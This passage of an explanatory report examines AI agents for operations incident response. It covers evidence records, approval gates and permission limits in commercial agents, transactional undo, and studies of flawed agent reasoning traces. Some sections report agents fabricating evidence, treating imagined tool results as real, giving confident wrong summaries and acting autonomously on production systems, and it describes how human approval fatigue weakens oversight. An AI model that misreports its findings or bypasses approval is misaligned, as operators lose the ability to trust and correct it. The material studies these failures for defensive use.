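Engineers at Huawei were at first reluctant to act on generated summaries during outages. They consistently said they adopted the tool mainly because they could verify individual hints. Even those who trusted the overall conclusion used the evidence section to understand the incident and decide what to look at next. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues don't say how many engineers gave feedback, and they had no comparison group whose reports lacked the section. Their account is good evidence that engineers like checkable numbers, but the study didn't test whether the numbers help engineers reject wrong diagnoses.

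### Right evidence, wrong summary

In some of Log-Insight's failed runs, the model already had the correct evidence. Two of the four runs that missed the cause involved a log with 398 columns. Descriptions of the columns used up most of the 46,000 characters available, leaving too little room to compare errors with successes. The researchers are working on a fix that gives the statistics priority.

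In the other two misses, and in several runs that ranked the true cause third or lower, the code had isolated the right signal and passed it to the language model. The model then gave it less weight than a rival explanation, typically because the signal was an obscure error code and the rival was more convincing as a story. Such a report therefore puts a persuasive but wrong explanation at the top and the true cause further down, among the percentages.

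Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had the same problem with its agent, Bits AI SRE. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe an incident in which a message queue fell behind because its servers had become slow to record progress. An early version of the agent made 12 tool calls, one of which found this cause. The other results included alarming but unrelated errors in another service, and the agent blamed something else in its summary.

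Datadog's early agent summarised everything at once. The newer agent tests each hypothesis against relevant data and, if the data support it, looks for a deeper cause. This produces a tree of accepted and rejected hypotheses. In one case, the early version reported that a program had crashed because it ran out of memory. The newer one continued and found that unusually large messages had filled the memory. The tree shows engineers where the agent stopped investigating and which alternatives, such as a memory leak, it dropped.

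Huawei is testing two other remedies. One makes the model list which evidence supports each claim before it writes any prose, and the other has a second model check that the order of the causes follows the statistics. Engineers can do something similar by reading the strongest evidence before the summary. If the strongest piece of evidence is unrelated to the top hypothesis, the report needs a closer look.

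### Gates, stop reasons and invisible gaps

A report can also fail because the agent stopped too early. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) addresses this in an agent for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers and restarts them when they fail. The agent posts its diagnosis in Slack as a reply to the alert. Its instructions require the model to cite evidence by number, list any signals it failed to retrieve, and write "Unknown" instead of inferring a missing value. Labels show whether each item came from the alert, a runbook, a past incident, a background file or a live query, so an engineer can notice when an apparent finding is only a line from a runbook.

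Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues found that models told to use only the supplied evidence still fall back on what they learned in training when that evidence is ambiguous, so instructions alone are weak protection. ARGUS therefore adds a sufficiency gate, which rejects a final report that lacks the minimum evidence for its type of alert. For a program that keeps crashing, the agent must have retrieved the program's state and its logs. For a storage or resource problem, it needs the state of the affected object and at least one metric or log. If the gate rejects a report, it reports which category of evidence is missing and the investigation continues.

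The gate catches an agent that has gathered very little evidence, but it checks only the categories of evidence, not whether the evidence is relevant. In the shop, an agent could satisfy the requirement by retrieving the payment service's state and a log full of slow requests, even though that evidence would fit a bad release and a slow database equally well.

ARGUS also records why each investigation ended, and there are six possible reasons:

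- the gate accepted the final report;
- the model answered in plain text without calling a tool;
- the investigation reached its maximum number of rounds;
- it used up its budget of tool calls;
- the language model's service returned an error;
- no tools were available.

Only the first stop reason means that the report passed the gate, so an engineer can quickly learn a lot by checking it. But the stop reason appears in an Evidence Coverage block that is collapsed by default at the end of the message. An engineer in a hurry may read a confident diagnosis without learning that the agent had run out of budget.

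The confidence label in ARGUS has a different weakness. It describes how smoothly the agent collected its evidence, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that the diagnosis is right. An early version asked the model how confident it was, but the answers varied between runs of the same scenario. The current version calculates the label from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of background sources that matched. If every call succeeds and at least two of the three kinds of source match, the label is "Very High". If four of five calls succeed, it is "High" with any matching source and "Medium" with none. The calculation is consistent and easy to recompute, but it counts a query to the wrong database as a success as long as the query returns data.

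The coverage block shows denied queries, but it doesn't show systems that ARGUS has no connection to, because ARGUS never queries them and so records no failure. If nobody had connected the shop's payment database, the report would not show that the agent had been unable to examine it. Senja and colleagues propose that future versions flag what they could not observe. Until then, a team could keep a short list of unconnected systems next to the agent's reports.

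ARGUS returns the earlier answer when the model repeats an identical query within an investigation. If an engineer restarts the payment service between the two queries, that answer could describe the service's memory before the restart. Diviner caches tool results only where its operators choose to, because old telemetry can become false evidence.

### Journals in commercial products

AWS Ops Agent keeps an investigation journal, which AWS describes as immutable. AWS says the journal documents the agent's reasoning, including how an engineer's instructions changed the investigation. The agent labels a validated hypothesis "cause" or "root cause", depending on how the hypothesis connects to the incident, and uses "hypothesis" for findings it couldn't connect to the incident.

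To illustrate how the agent tests rival hypotheses, AWS describes a checkout service that slows down at peak traffic. The agent considers three possible causes. The first is a configuration change made 20 minutes earlier, which the agent rules out because it affected only the amount of detail in the logs. The second is a slow payment gateway, which the agent classifies as a symptom because it slowed down after checkout did. The third is the pool of database connections, which is 94% full. The agent names the pool as the root cause because the timing matches the start of the trouble and no evidence contradicts it.

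An engineer can verify the two eliminations quickly, one by reading the configuration change and the other by comparing two start times. The conclusion is weaker, because a slow query could produce the same 94%. The number of connections in use is roughly the request rate multiplied by how long each request holds a connection, so anything that slows requests also fills the pool. "Nothing contradicts it" is only as strong as the tests the agent tried, and an engineer reading the journal should look for a test that could have contradicted the conclusion. Here, that might be checking whether requests spent their time waiting for a connection or using one.

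A full journal can be long, so AWS has offered two views of it since August 2026. A Summary tab shows the current hypothesis, its supporting evidence and the next steps, and a Timeline tab holds the full chronological record. Entries for tool calls also show the results of safety checks. An engineer who disagrees with a step can message the agent during the investigation. Since October, engineers have also been able to "fork" the investigation from any message and follow another line without altering the original. In the shop, an engineer could return to the point where the agent dismissed an old deployment and ask it to consider a slow leak. This comes close to the tracing that Bainbridge wanted operators to have.

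Teams can also retrieve the journal with their own software. AWS's *ListJournalRecords* documents a command that lists an investigation's records and can filter them by type. The *API Reference* of a community library for the product lists separate types for plans, activities, observations, symptoms and findings, among others. By filtering on these types, a team could collect the findings from last month's incidents and read them alongside the observations that preceded them.

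AWS also offers an automatic Review, which rates a finished investigation as helpful or not helpful and scores it on several criteria. Unlike Diviner's Review Agent, it runs after the agent has reached its conclusion, and only when someone launches it. It could help a team choose which reports to read closely. But a report can be helpful and still name the wrong cause, so engineers still need to check the evidence when the rating is favourable.

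Microsoft's example has a simpler layout. Under each hypothesis, the agent lists what it checked and what it found, and marks the hypothesis "VALIDATED" or "INVALIDATED". An engineer can read this at a glance, but the example has no label for a hypothesis that the agent couldn't test, such as one whose log search timed out.

### Errors that a faithful record preserves

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that Diviner can still choose the wrong query or misread a valid result. Recording where evidence came from (its provenance) lets engineers inspect such errors but does not prevent them.

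Many databases have a primary copy, which accepts changes, and replicas, which serve reports. Suppose E2 in the payment incident had measured a replica. The query would have succeeded, the time range would have been right, and the hypothesis would have cited the record correctly. A Review Agent that compares the conclusion with the record would probably have approved the hypothesis. The "Target" field would have shown the error, but only an engineer who knows that payments depend on the primary copy would have recognized it.

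A record can also describe the query that the agent intended instead of the one it ran. In May 2026, AWS fixed a fault that could make the agent's log queries use the wrong dates. If a record had stored "Thursday, 01:00 to 02:15" while the query covered Wednesday, an engineer reading it would have found nothing wrong. Records should therefore contain the exact query the agent sent, and rerunning one or two queries is safer than reading them all.

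An agent can misinterpret a result even when the query is right. The median in E2 is 4 milliseconds, so half of the database queries were at least that fast. If 3% of them took ten seconds, the median would barely move, yet thousands of customers could be waiting. The record supports "the typical query was normal", but the agent concluded "the database is not slow". To catch this, an engineer has to compare the observation with the conclusion and notice that the conclusion is broader.

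An empty result can also mislead, because Diviner's four classes describe what happened to a query but can't show whether the data reached the store. If the program that forwards logs has crashed, a search for errors will succeed and find none. An engineer can test for this by searching the same source and period for something that must be there, such as ordinary successful requests. If those are missing too, the empty result is not evidence that there were no errors.

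The hardest errors to find come from queries the agent never made. E3 shows memory climbing on the new payment version and staying level on the old one, and E4 shows that nobody changed the configuration. But if the load balancer had been sending most of the traffic to the servers with the new version, their memory might have climbed for that reason, and every record in the table would look the same. A query for requests per server, split by version, would separate the two explanations, but an engineer would have to think of it without help from the record.

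## How runbook steps are shown, approved and undone

A runbook can include checks that somebody wrote down after an earlier incident, such as comparing requests per server across versions. An engineer woken at two in the morning may not think of that comparison without the runbook. When an agent follows a runbook, the engineer can also compare the agent's actions with the prescribed steps. Some runbooks end in a change to the system, which somebody has to approve and may later have to reverse.

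### From a written guide to a plan

A runbook step usually has four parts: a title, instructions, the expected outcome and a rule for choosing the next step. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft runbook for drops in a service's availability, which an agent can complete without fixing anything. The agent first looks up the most common error in the logs and stops if it is a known issue. Otherwise, it checks for recent code changes and recommends a rollback if the error comes from a changed file. If not, it checks whether a service that the affected one depends on lost availability at the same time, and if so passes the incident to the team that owns that service. If none of these applies, an engineer takes over.

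Many runbooks are too vague for an agent to follow. Mao and colleagues labelled the problems in 92 runbooks from nine Microsoft teams. Unclear instructions, including conditions that nobody could measure, made up 37.4% of the problems. Faulty database instructions, most often queries with fixed values such as a time range, made up another 27.2%. Suppose the query in the shop's runbook covers only releases from the last 24 hours. The payment release went out on Monday and the alert fired on Thursday, so the query would correctly return nothing, and the agent would take the "no recent release" branch, which leads away from the cause.

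Researchers have tried several ways of turning such documents into executable programs. *AutoTSG* (2022) combined machine learning with program synthesis, which generates code automatically. On 50 Microsoft guides, it parsed statements for execution with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91, so about 6% of what it extracted was wrong and it missed about 9% of what it should have found. *LLexus* describes an agent that uses a language model to turn a guide into a self-contained workflow. To check such a workflow, an engineer has to compare the program with the original guide.

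StepFly instead keeps the original guide and adds a small graph of its steps, with arrows for the possible transitions and conditions on some of them. Mao and colleagues argue that people can verify this graph more easily than a complete workflow or a large knowledge graph like the one *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds from the same kind of guide. The language model that draws StepFly's graph finds the steps almost perfectly, but about 9% of its arrows are wrong, and about 8% of its conditions don't match the guide's meaning, usually because they are too simple. The people who wrote the guide review the graph before the agent uses it, and they should probably spend most of their time on the arrows and conditions. For example, if the condition "memory climbs only on the new version" were shortened to "memory climbs", the shop's agent could recommend a rollback when a rush of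 customers caused the climb.

StepFly also extracts the guide's database queries in advance, so the agent supplies only the parameters. One query in the availability runbook has 51 lines and 11 parameters. An engineer can check 11 values during an incident, but would struggle to proofread 51 lines that a model has just rewritten.

### Finding the runbook and following it

*Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves the stored runbooks whose names most closely match the fault. If none is close enough, a language model writes a new one. The system then converts the runbook into code, runs it, and compares the result with past incidents to decide what to examine next.

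Each stage can mislead an engineer. The shop's alert is about checkout, so a search by name would probably return "Slow checkout" and miss "Memory growth in payments". A generated procedure may look just like one the team has used for years, so the display should label it as generated. Converting a procedure to code stops the agent from skipping steps, but it also removes the pauses in which an engineer could intervene. This is acceptable if the procedure only runs queries, but risky if it makes changes.

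Pei and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by injecting 90 faults of nine types into a demonstration shop. It scored 70.89% for naming the faulty component and 57.12% for naming the type of fault, an average of 64.01%. An agent that used the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, but chose its own steps scored 47.67% and 23.33%, an average of 35.50%. The paper calls these averages localization accuracy in places, although they also include the scores for naming the type of fault.

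A further test with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, suggests that agents also need instructions on how to use runbooks. The full system averaged 54.06%, compared with 27.50% without those instructions and 15.39% without the runbooks themselves. Current models may need less guidance, and real incidents vary more than the nine types of injected fault tested.

In StepFly's test on 80 real incidents, a run succeeded only if both its path and its conclusion matched an engineer's. With GPT-4.1, StepFly succeeded in 94.38% of runs, compared with 71.25% for a freely reasoning agent, which often stopped midway or wrote incorrect queries. Experienced engineers had revised all 15 runbooks beforehand, so the result shows what an agent can do with good runbooks. Most of the 92 runbooks that Mao and colleagues examined needed work first.

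### Steps that did not run

StepFly marks every step and arrow as unknown, enabled or disabled. When a step finishes, the agent enables the arrows whose conditions hold and disables the others. The next step can start once none of its incoming arrows is unknown and at least one is enabled. StepFly logs queries and other actions and posts them to the incident system, where engineers can review them.

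StepFly disables an arrow when its condition is false, but it also disables all the arrows leaving a step that fails after several attempts. "Disabled" can therefore mean that a check was unnecessary or that it never ran because an earlier query failed, and an engineer should be able to tell which.

Running checks in parallel can also leave gaps in an investigation. When Mao and colleagues rewrote the availability runbook to run its three checks in parallel, the agent sometimes found a strong correlation with another service while it was still analysing recent deployments, and then cancelled the deployment check. This saves time, and about 73% of that runbook's incidents did come from another service. But a single release can break both services, in which case the cancelled check could have revealed the cause.

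The shop's runbook could show all of this in one table. The steps and values below are invented.

| Step | Runs only if | Parameters | Expected | Observed | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate first attempts from retries | The checkout alert is active | Thu 01:00–02:15 | Retries explain the extra traffic | They do | Done |
| 2. List payment releases | Step 1 points to payments | Last 7 days | At least one release | Monday, 10:00 | Changed: the runbook specifies 24 hours |
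| 3. Compare memory by version | Step 2 finds a release | Mon 10:00–Thu 02:15 | Memory climbs only on the new version | 3.0 to 7.6 GB on the new version; level on the old | Done |
| 4. Compare requests per server by version | Step 3 finds a difference | Same period | Equal traffic | None | Failed: timeout |
| 5. Inspect the network | Step 3 finds no difference | None | None | None | Skipped: condition false |

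The table gives the original value for step 2, so an engineer can see at once that the agent was right to change it. Step 4 needs attention before anyone approves a rollback, because uneven traffic is still a possible explanation. Without the last column, steps 4 and 5 would look the same.

### Approval in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent has two run modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve actions, so a team should make sure that whoever is on call has it.

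Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, including Kubernetes commands. The agent can still send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without asking. Engineers can restrict these actions with tool access policies, which set each tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny" and override the run mode where they match. They can also add hooks, which run safety checks before or after particular tool calls. In the shop, a team might allow log queries, require approval for any message to customers and deny refunds.

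The defaults have changed since July 2025, when Microsoft told users that the agent needed their approval for any action it took on their behalf. Microsoft's later documentation gives the following settings.

| Setting | Microsoft, March 2026 | Microsoft, June 2026 | Microsoft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for an incident response plan | Review | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Default for a scheduled task | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
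| Default for the agent as a whole | Review | Review | Review |
| Effect of the agent-wide mode | Upper limit on every plan and task | Applies where a plan or task has no mode of its own | Applies where a plan or task has no mode of its own |
| Recommended mode for production incidents | Review | Review | Review |

Under the March rules, leaving the whole agent in Review meant that no incident plan could act alone. Since June, an incident plan can be in Autonomous mode even when the agent is set to Review, so the team has to check each plan's mode. The new default for these plans also differs from Microsoft's recommendation for production incidents.

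Permissions limit the effect of this change. New agents can read resources but not modify them, and an agent without the necessary permission requests temporary access even in Autonomous mode. The default matters once a team grants write access. Microsoft states that even then the agent never runs delete commands and can't modify resources an administrator has locked as read-only. Microsoft advises teams to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks before switching anything to Autonomous.

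### What AWS's agent may now execute

AWS took longer to let its agent make changes. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. The agent produced mitigation plans with steps to resolve the incident, confirm that the fix worked and revert the change, but people or another agent had to carry them out. Since 25 August 2026, the agent has been able to carry out approved operations itself.

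Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, explains how AWS limits what the agent can change. The customer first gives the agent a role, which sets the maximum permissions it can receive. AWS's ready-made role excludes little apart from services that manage identities and credentials. When an engineer approves an operation, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation and its target. Approval to roll back payments would therefore not let the agent change the database. AWS's *API ApprovalAction* shows that an approval can include the identifier of the paused tool call that requested it.

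Some operations remain forbidden even if the role permits them and an engineer approves. The agent won't delete resources such as servers or databases, change the boundaries on its own permissions, or hand a role to another service, which could indirectly give it more access. It can run only operations on a list that AWS maintains.

That list can prevent the agent from carrying out part of a plan. Takayama broke a demonstration system by deleting the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a mitigation plan to restore the rule but couldn't execute it, because adding such a rule wasn't on the list. In another scenario, Takayama approved a plan to add a missing network route, and the application recovered. A plan would be more useful if it marked the steps the agent cannot perform, because an engineer might otherwise discover them only after approving it.

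These controls ensure that the agent does what the engineer approved. They can't protect against a mistaken approval, so the engineer also needs a way to undo the step.

### Transactional undo in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed an agent that repairs systems without asking anyone and reverses its own failed attempts. They borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

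*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy nodes

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair attempt then has four steps.

1. The agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state.

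STRATUS saves the state of each resource before changing it, and undoes its changes by restoring these states in reverse order. It rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "transactional no-regression", meaning that after any completed attempt, severity is no higher than when the agent detected the failure. They prove it by showing that a successful attempt can't raise severity and a failed one returns the system to its previous state, so no sequence of attempts can leave severity higher than it started.

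The guarantee depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and each attempt has a limited number of commands. The command limit is easy to enforce, but the other two conditions are hard to guarantee in production. STRATUS can make its own agents take turns, but an engineer or an automatic scaling program may change the same service during an attempt. Exact undo is even harder, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems. For example, restoring the shop's old configuration would not recall a confirmation email or reverse a duplicate card payment.

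*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why an agent's changes become harder to undo as the task grows. An agent may edit files, insert database rows and call a web service, and each of these systems keeps versions in its own way or not at all. If several agents work at once, undoing one agent's changes must not remove another's. The paper proposes giving each task a single identifier across all systems, so that software can find each change and either restore a snapshot or run a compensating action. A refund, for example, compensates for a payment without erasing it.

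Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers less than an on-call engineer might expect. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an attempt to install a faulty version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Customers would be exposed to the severity of 30, although the other agents never see it. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents only read data. In the shop, memory use keeps climbing during the investigation, so severity can rise even if the agent does nothing wrong. STRATUS would also count a restart of the payment service as a success, although the leak would remain.

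STRATUS solved far more repair problems in tests when it could undo failed attempts before retrying. Using GPT-4o, it solved nine of 13 problems with undo, three when Chen and colleagues let it retry without undo, and two with a single attempt. The full system took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem, which is a long time to experiment on a live payment service, while a single attempt took just over one minute.

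STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems in another benchmark, but in eight problems it relied on a weakness of the test, where restarting the failed program made the injected fault disappear. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not work on real, persistent faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) classes the evidence for STRATUS as benchmark-level, a lower level than the evidence for systems in production use.

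### How carefully people read approval requests

Undo limits the damage from a bad approval, but an approval gate should stop bad actions before they run, and it only works if somebody reads the request. The best recent figures concern coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked developers for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic initially reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

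Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. Testing reviewers with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The website Hyrax reported that Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the classifier's rate stayed flat.

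Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, and they may not carry over to operations. A developer may see dozens of prompts an hour for routine commands, while an on-call engineer may see two in a night, both for production changes, and will probably read them more carefully. But the engineer may also be tired and under pressure to restore service. The decline over a session is the most relevant result for operations, because it suggests that a team shouldn't make its engineers review harmless requests.

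The simplest remedy is to ask engineers for approval less often. Azure SRE Agent runs read commands without approval, so the five checks in the shop's runbook would produce no prompts and the rollback would produce one. A classifier could remove more prompts, but the one in Anthropic's test still missed 116 dangerous commands. A fixed prohibition is safer for changes that nobody can undo.

Risk tiers let a team treat actions differently. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* assigns a risk level to types of action and notes whether people can reverse them. Muting an alert is low-risk because an engineer can cancel it at any time. Resolve AI still requires approval for every action, so the labels help engineers decide where to look more closely but don't reduce the number of prompts. Tiers also depend on context, since muting the checkout alert is easy to reverse but could hide the shop's outage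 from the next engineer on call.

Engineers can also review a whole plan at once. Hyrax reported that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and inferred that developers read plans carefully. That is plausible, but people may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. A plan does give a reviewer more to judge, such as the order of the steps and whether a check is missing. However, the system can change between approval and the last step. In ServiceNow's *Execute Ansible automations for incidents*, the engineer instead reviews the inputs, approves each automated step and confirms each manual one. For the shop, a sensible compromise would be one approval for the whole rollback that lapses as soon as an observation differs from the result listed in the plan.

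### An approval request for the payment rollback

Microsoft's documentation includes a sample approval request from 3:47 a.m. An application is using 94% of its memory, and the agent recommends a restart. It cites two hours of rising memory use, no recent deployments, and a similar earlier issue that a restart resolved. After approval, memory use falls to 42% and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

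The request specifies its target and includes evidence, which makes it better than "Restart the server?" The earlier incident shows that a restart brings memory down, but it also suggests that the fault came back. The request omits this possibility, and the check after the restart is too early to detect a slow leak.

The example below is a request for the shop's rollback, made after the agent has successfully repeated step 4 and stored the result as evidence record E5. The version numbers, server counts and durations are invented.

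| Part | Request |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Return the payment service from version 8.3 to 8.2 on the 10 servers (of 20) that run 8.3, two at a time |
| Reason | Since Monday, memory has climbed from 3.0 to 7.6 GB on 8.3 and stayed level on 8.2 (E3). Both versions receive equal traffic (E5) |
| Still unknown | What fills the memory |
| Expected effect | Payments speed up within 10 minutes. Capacity falls by 10% while each pair restarts |
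| Also removed | A correction to the wording of receipts. Version 8.3 contains no security patches or database changes |
| Before starting | Save a memory profile from one 8.3 server, because the restart erases it |
| Stop if | Payment errors rise after the first pair |
| Success check | For 30 minutes, 99% of checkouts finish within two seconds and the payment queue stays empty. After 12 hours, memory is still near 3.0 GB |
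| Undo | Reinstall 8.3 on the same servers, which takes 5 minutes. The leak returns, but memory needs more than two days to reach its present level |
| Valid until | 02:45, or until anyone changes the payment service |

The check takes 12 hours because the leak is slow. At 0.07 GB an hour, a leak that continued after the rollback would add more than 0.8 GB in that time, which is easy to see on a graph. After 30 minutes it would have added less than 0.04 GB.

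The "Also removed" row matters for the undo as well. If version 8.3 had changed the format of the payment database, version 8.2 might not be able to read recent orders, and the rollback could cause a second outage.

The last row protects against a late approval. An engineer may open the request at 02:40, after a colleague has started changing the payment service's configuration. The software should therefore check the service's state again when the engineer presses the button, and issue a new request if anything has changed.

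## Tests of agents' recorded reasoning on known faults

An engineer asked to roll back the payment release didn't watch the investigation behind the request. The engineer can check the investigation trace, which holds the agent's plans, queries, results and stated reasoning, for mistakes. Researchers can't easily study during real incidents whether this check exposes a wrong conclusion, because nobody yet knows the true cause. They instead break test systems on purpose (fault injection), let agents investigate, and compare the flaws in each trace with the errors in the agent's answer.

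### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed list of such flaws. The researchers tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 300 faults in two demonstration systems. To separate reasoning from data handling, they extracted the alerts in advance and supplied a map of the dependencies between components. Each model had to return three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component, a type of fault and the path by which the fault had spread.

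The models ran in three workflows. In "Straight-Shot", a model saw all the alerts and the whole map and answered in one pass. In "ReAct", it alternated between reasoning and tool calls. In "Plan-and-Execute", it wrote a plan first and revised it as results came in. One model couldn't call tools, so it ran only Straight-Shot. The 16 combinations of model and workflow produced 19,200 runs across four input layouts. Repeats with logs, metrics or request traces removed brought the total to 48,000.

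The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. Tools helped some models describe a valid path but seldom helped them find the cause. Removing the request traces often improved the answers, because the models had focused too much on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a server.

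The researchers built their list of failures by reading 30 outputs and then refining the definitions over seven rounds of 20 more outputs each. GPT-5 used the finished list to label 3,073 traces. Two authors reviewed 30 of these, about 1%, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Group | Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
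| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert, metric or log that isn't in the data |
| General | Temporal misordering | Names a cause that began after its supposed effect |
| General | Spurious causal attribution | Claims a link that neither the alerts nor the map support |
| General | Insufficient evidence | Relies on evidence too weak or too general for the claim |
| General | Anchoring | Settles on one hypothesis early and neglects the others |
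| General | Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy |
| General | Internal contradiction | Makes statements that can't all be true |
| Diagnostic | Metric misinterpretation | Misreads what a measurement means, such as its direction |
| Diagnostic | Confused provenance | Blames the component that shows the symptom |
| Diagnostic | Unjustified specificity | Blames one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out |
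| Diagnostic | Arbitrary evidence selection | Picks evidence without sensible priorities |
| Procedural | Failure to update | Keeps a claim that later results contradict |
| Procedural | Simulated results | Treats an imagined tool result as real |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Speculates at length or in circles |
| Procedural | Repetition | Repeats plans or reasoning without progress |
| Procedural | Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a figure that affects the conclusion |

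The average trace contained about five of these failures, so an engineer who rejected every flawed trace would have rejected nearly all the traces, including many that led to the right answer.

### What a reviewer might see in the payment incident

Engineers can easily check for fabricated evidence if the trace keeps the raw results. For example, when an agent's report mentions "out of memory" errors in the payment log, the engineer can search the stored results for that phrase. If it isn't there, the claim has no support.

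Catching temporal misordering requires comparing two timestamps. For example, the agent might blame a retry storm for slow payments when payments slowed at 01:40 and retries began to rise at 01:50. The explanation sounds reasonable because the retries did make things worse later, but they can't have started the slowdown.

Engineers can spot anchoring from the order of an agent's queries. If an agent suspects the payment database but finds that the database's typical query time is normal, it should move on to something else. If its next six queries are also about the database, it has probably stopped considering alternatives. An engineer who reads only the final report could miss this, because the report might present those six queries as thoroughness.

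An agent can mistake a symptom for the source of a fault, for example by blaming the checkout service because its log is full of timeouts. The engineer can check which service checkout was waiting for. If it was payments, the agent should have gone on to investigate payments.

### Flaws that go with wrong answers

For each failure, Riddell and colleagues compared the share of correct answers among traces that contained it, *p*₁, with the share among traces that didn't, *p*₀. They reported the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update stood out because each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers and a ratio below 0.55.

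For example, if 35% of answers were right when the trace showed no anchoring, a ratio of 0.55 would mean that about 19% were right when it did. Anchoring is a good reason for a reviewer to doubt a conclusion, but its absence is weak reassurance, since 65% of the answers without it would still be wrong.

Traces with confused provenance or insufficient evidence, two failures that look serious, were correct more often than traces without them. This is an artefact of the scoring. Models had to supply three hypotheses even if they had only one good one, and the study counted a trace as correct if any hypothesis was right and as flawed if any was flawed, so a trace with a correct first guess and a poor third one counted as both. An engineer reading a report with a single hypothesis should still worry about both failures.

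The comparison can't show that the flaws caused the wrong answers, because a difficult fault may make an agent both repeat itself and fail. The six models are also far behind those of late 2026, so their error rates don't describe current agents. The list is still a useful guide to what can go wrong.

### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also reach the right answer without establishing that it is right. OpenRCA, a widely used test from 2025, gives an agent half an hour of telemetry and asks for the component that failed, the reason, the time of onset or a combination of these. Its labels give only the cause, so an agent that guesses well scores the same as one that traces the fault. *EviRCA* (2026) describes the agent supplied with the test as a planner that repeatedly instructs an executor, which writes and runs programs on the raw data. The best model in 2025 solved 11.34%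 of the cases, a score now mainly of historical interest.

In *OpenRCA 2.0* (June 2026), Fang, Yang and colleagues added the missing part, a verified path from cause to symptom for each of 500 cases. They built each path by working forward from the known fault and verifying each step by which it spread. They then tested 11 frontier models. On average, the models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. So roughly one in five answers that named a correct service lacked such a path. The models found the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases.

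In the shop example, an ungrounded answer might correctly identify the payment release as the cause but wrongly claim that it slowed checkout by overloading the database. Rolling back the release would still work, but an engineer who believed the explanation might also pay for database capacity the shop doesn't need.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, found a similar proportion in November 2026 for faults in data pipelines, the programs that move and transform a company's data. They scored evidence by what the agent opened, as recorded by its tools:

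evidence recall = (items on the reference path that the agent inspected) / (all items on that path)

In an example from Kwok and colleagues, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an exchange rate is out of date. Two agents name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One has inspected the rates and the payments and followed the chain to the dashboard, so its recall is 1. The other has read little beyond the dashboard figure and a log, and its recall is one third. The researchers treat a correct answer with a recall below one half as a lucky guess. Seven commercial models were right 48% of the time on average, and 18% of a typical model's correct answers were lucky guesses.

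With this score, an agent can get credit for opening a table it then ignores, and one that proves its case by a different valid route loses credit. Results also depend heavily on how much evidence the test requires. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on Kubernetes faults in which agents found the cause in 76% of cases but met the test's standard for complete evidence in only 38%.

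### How right and wrong investigations differ

Lu, Fang and colleagues examined 5,000 investigations of 500 faults in a demonstration ticket-booking system in *Beyond Fault Localization* (August 2026). They ran nine agent designs on the model Qwen 3.5 Plus and reran one of them on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best Qwen agent named a faulty service in 79.6% of cases, and the Sonnet agent did so in 90.0%.

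The researchers also compared each agent's account of how the fault spread with the true route. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented links:

F1 = 2 × (links in both accounts) / (links in the agent's account + links in the true route)

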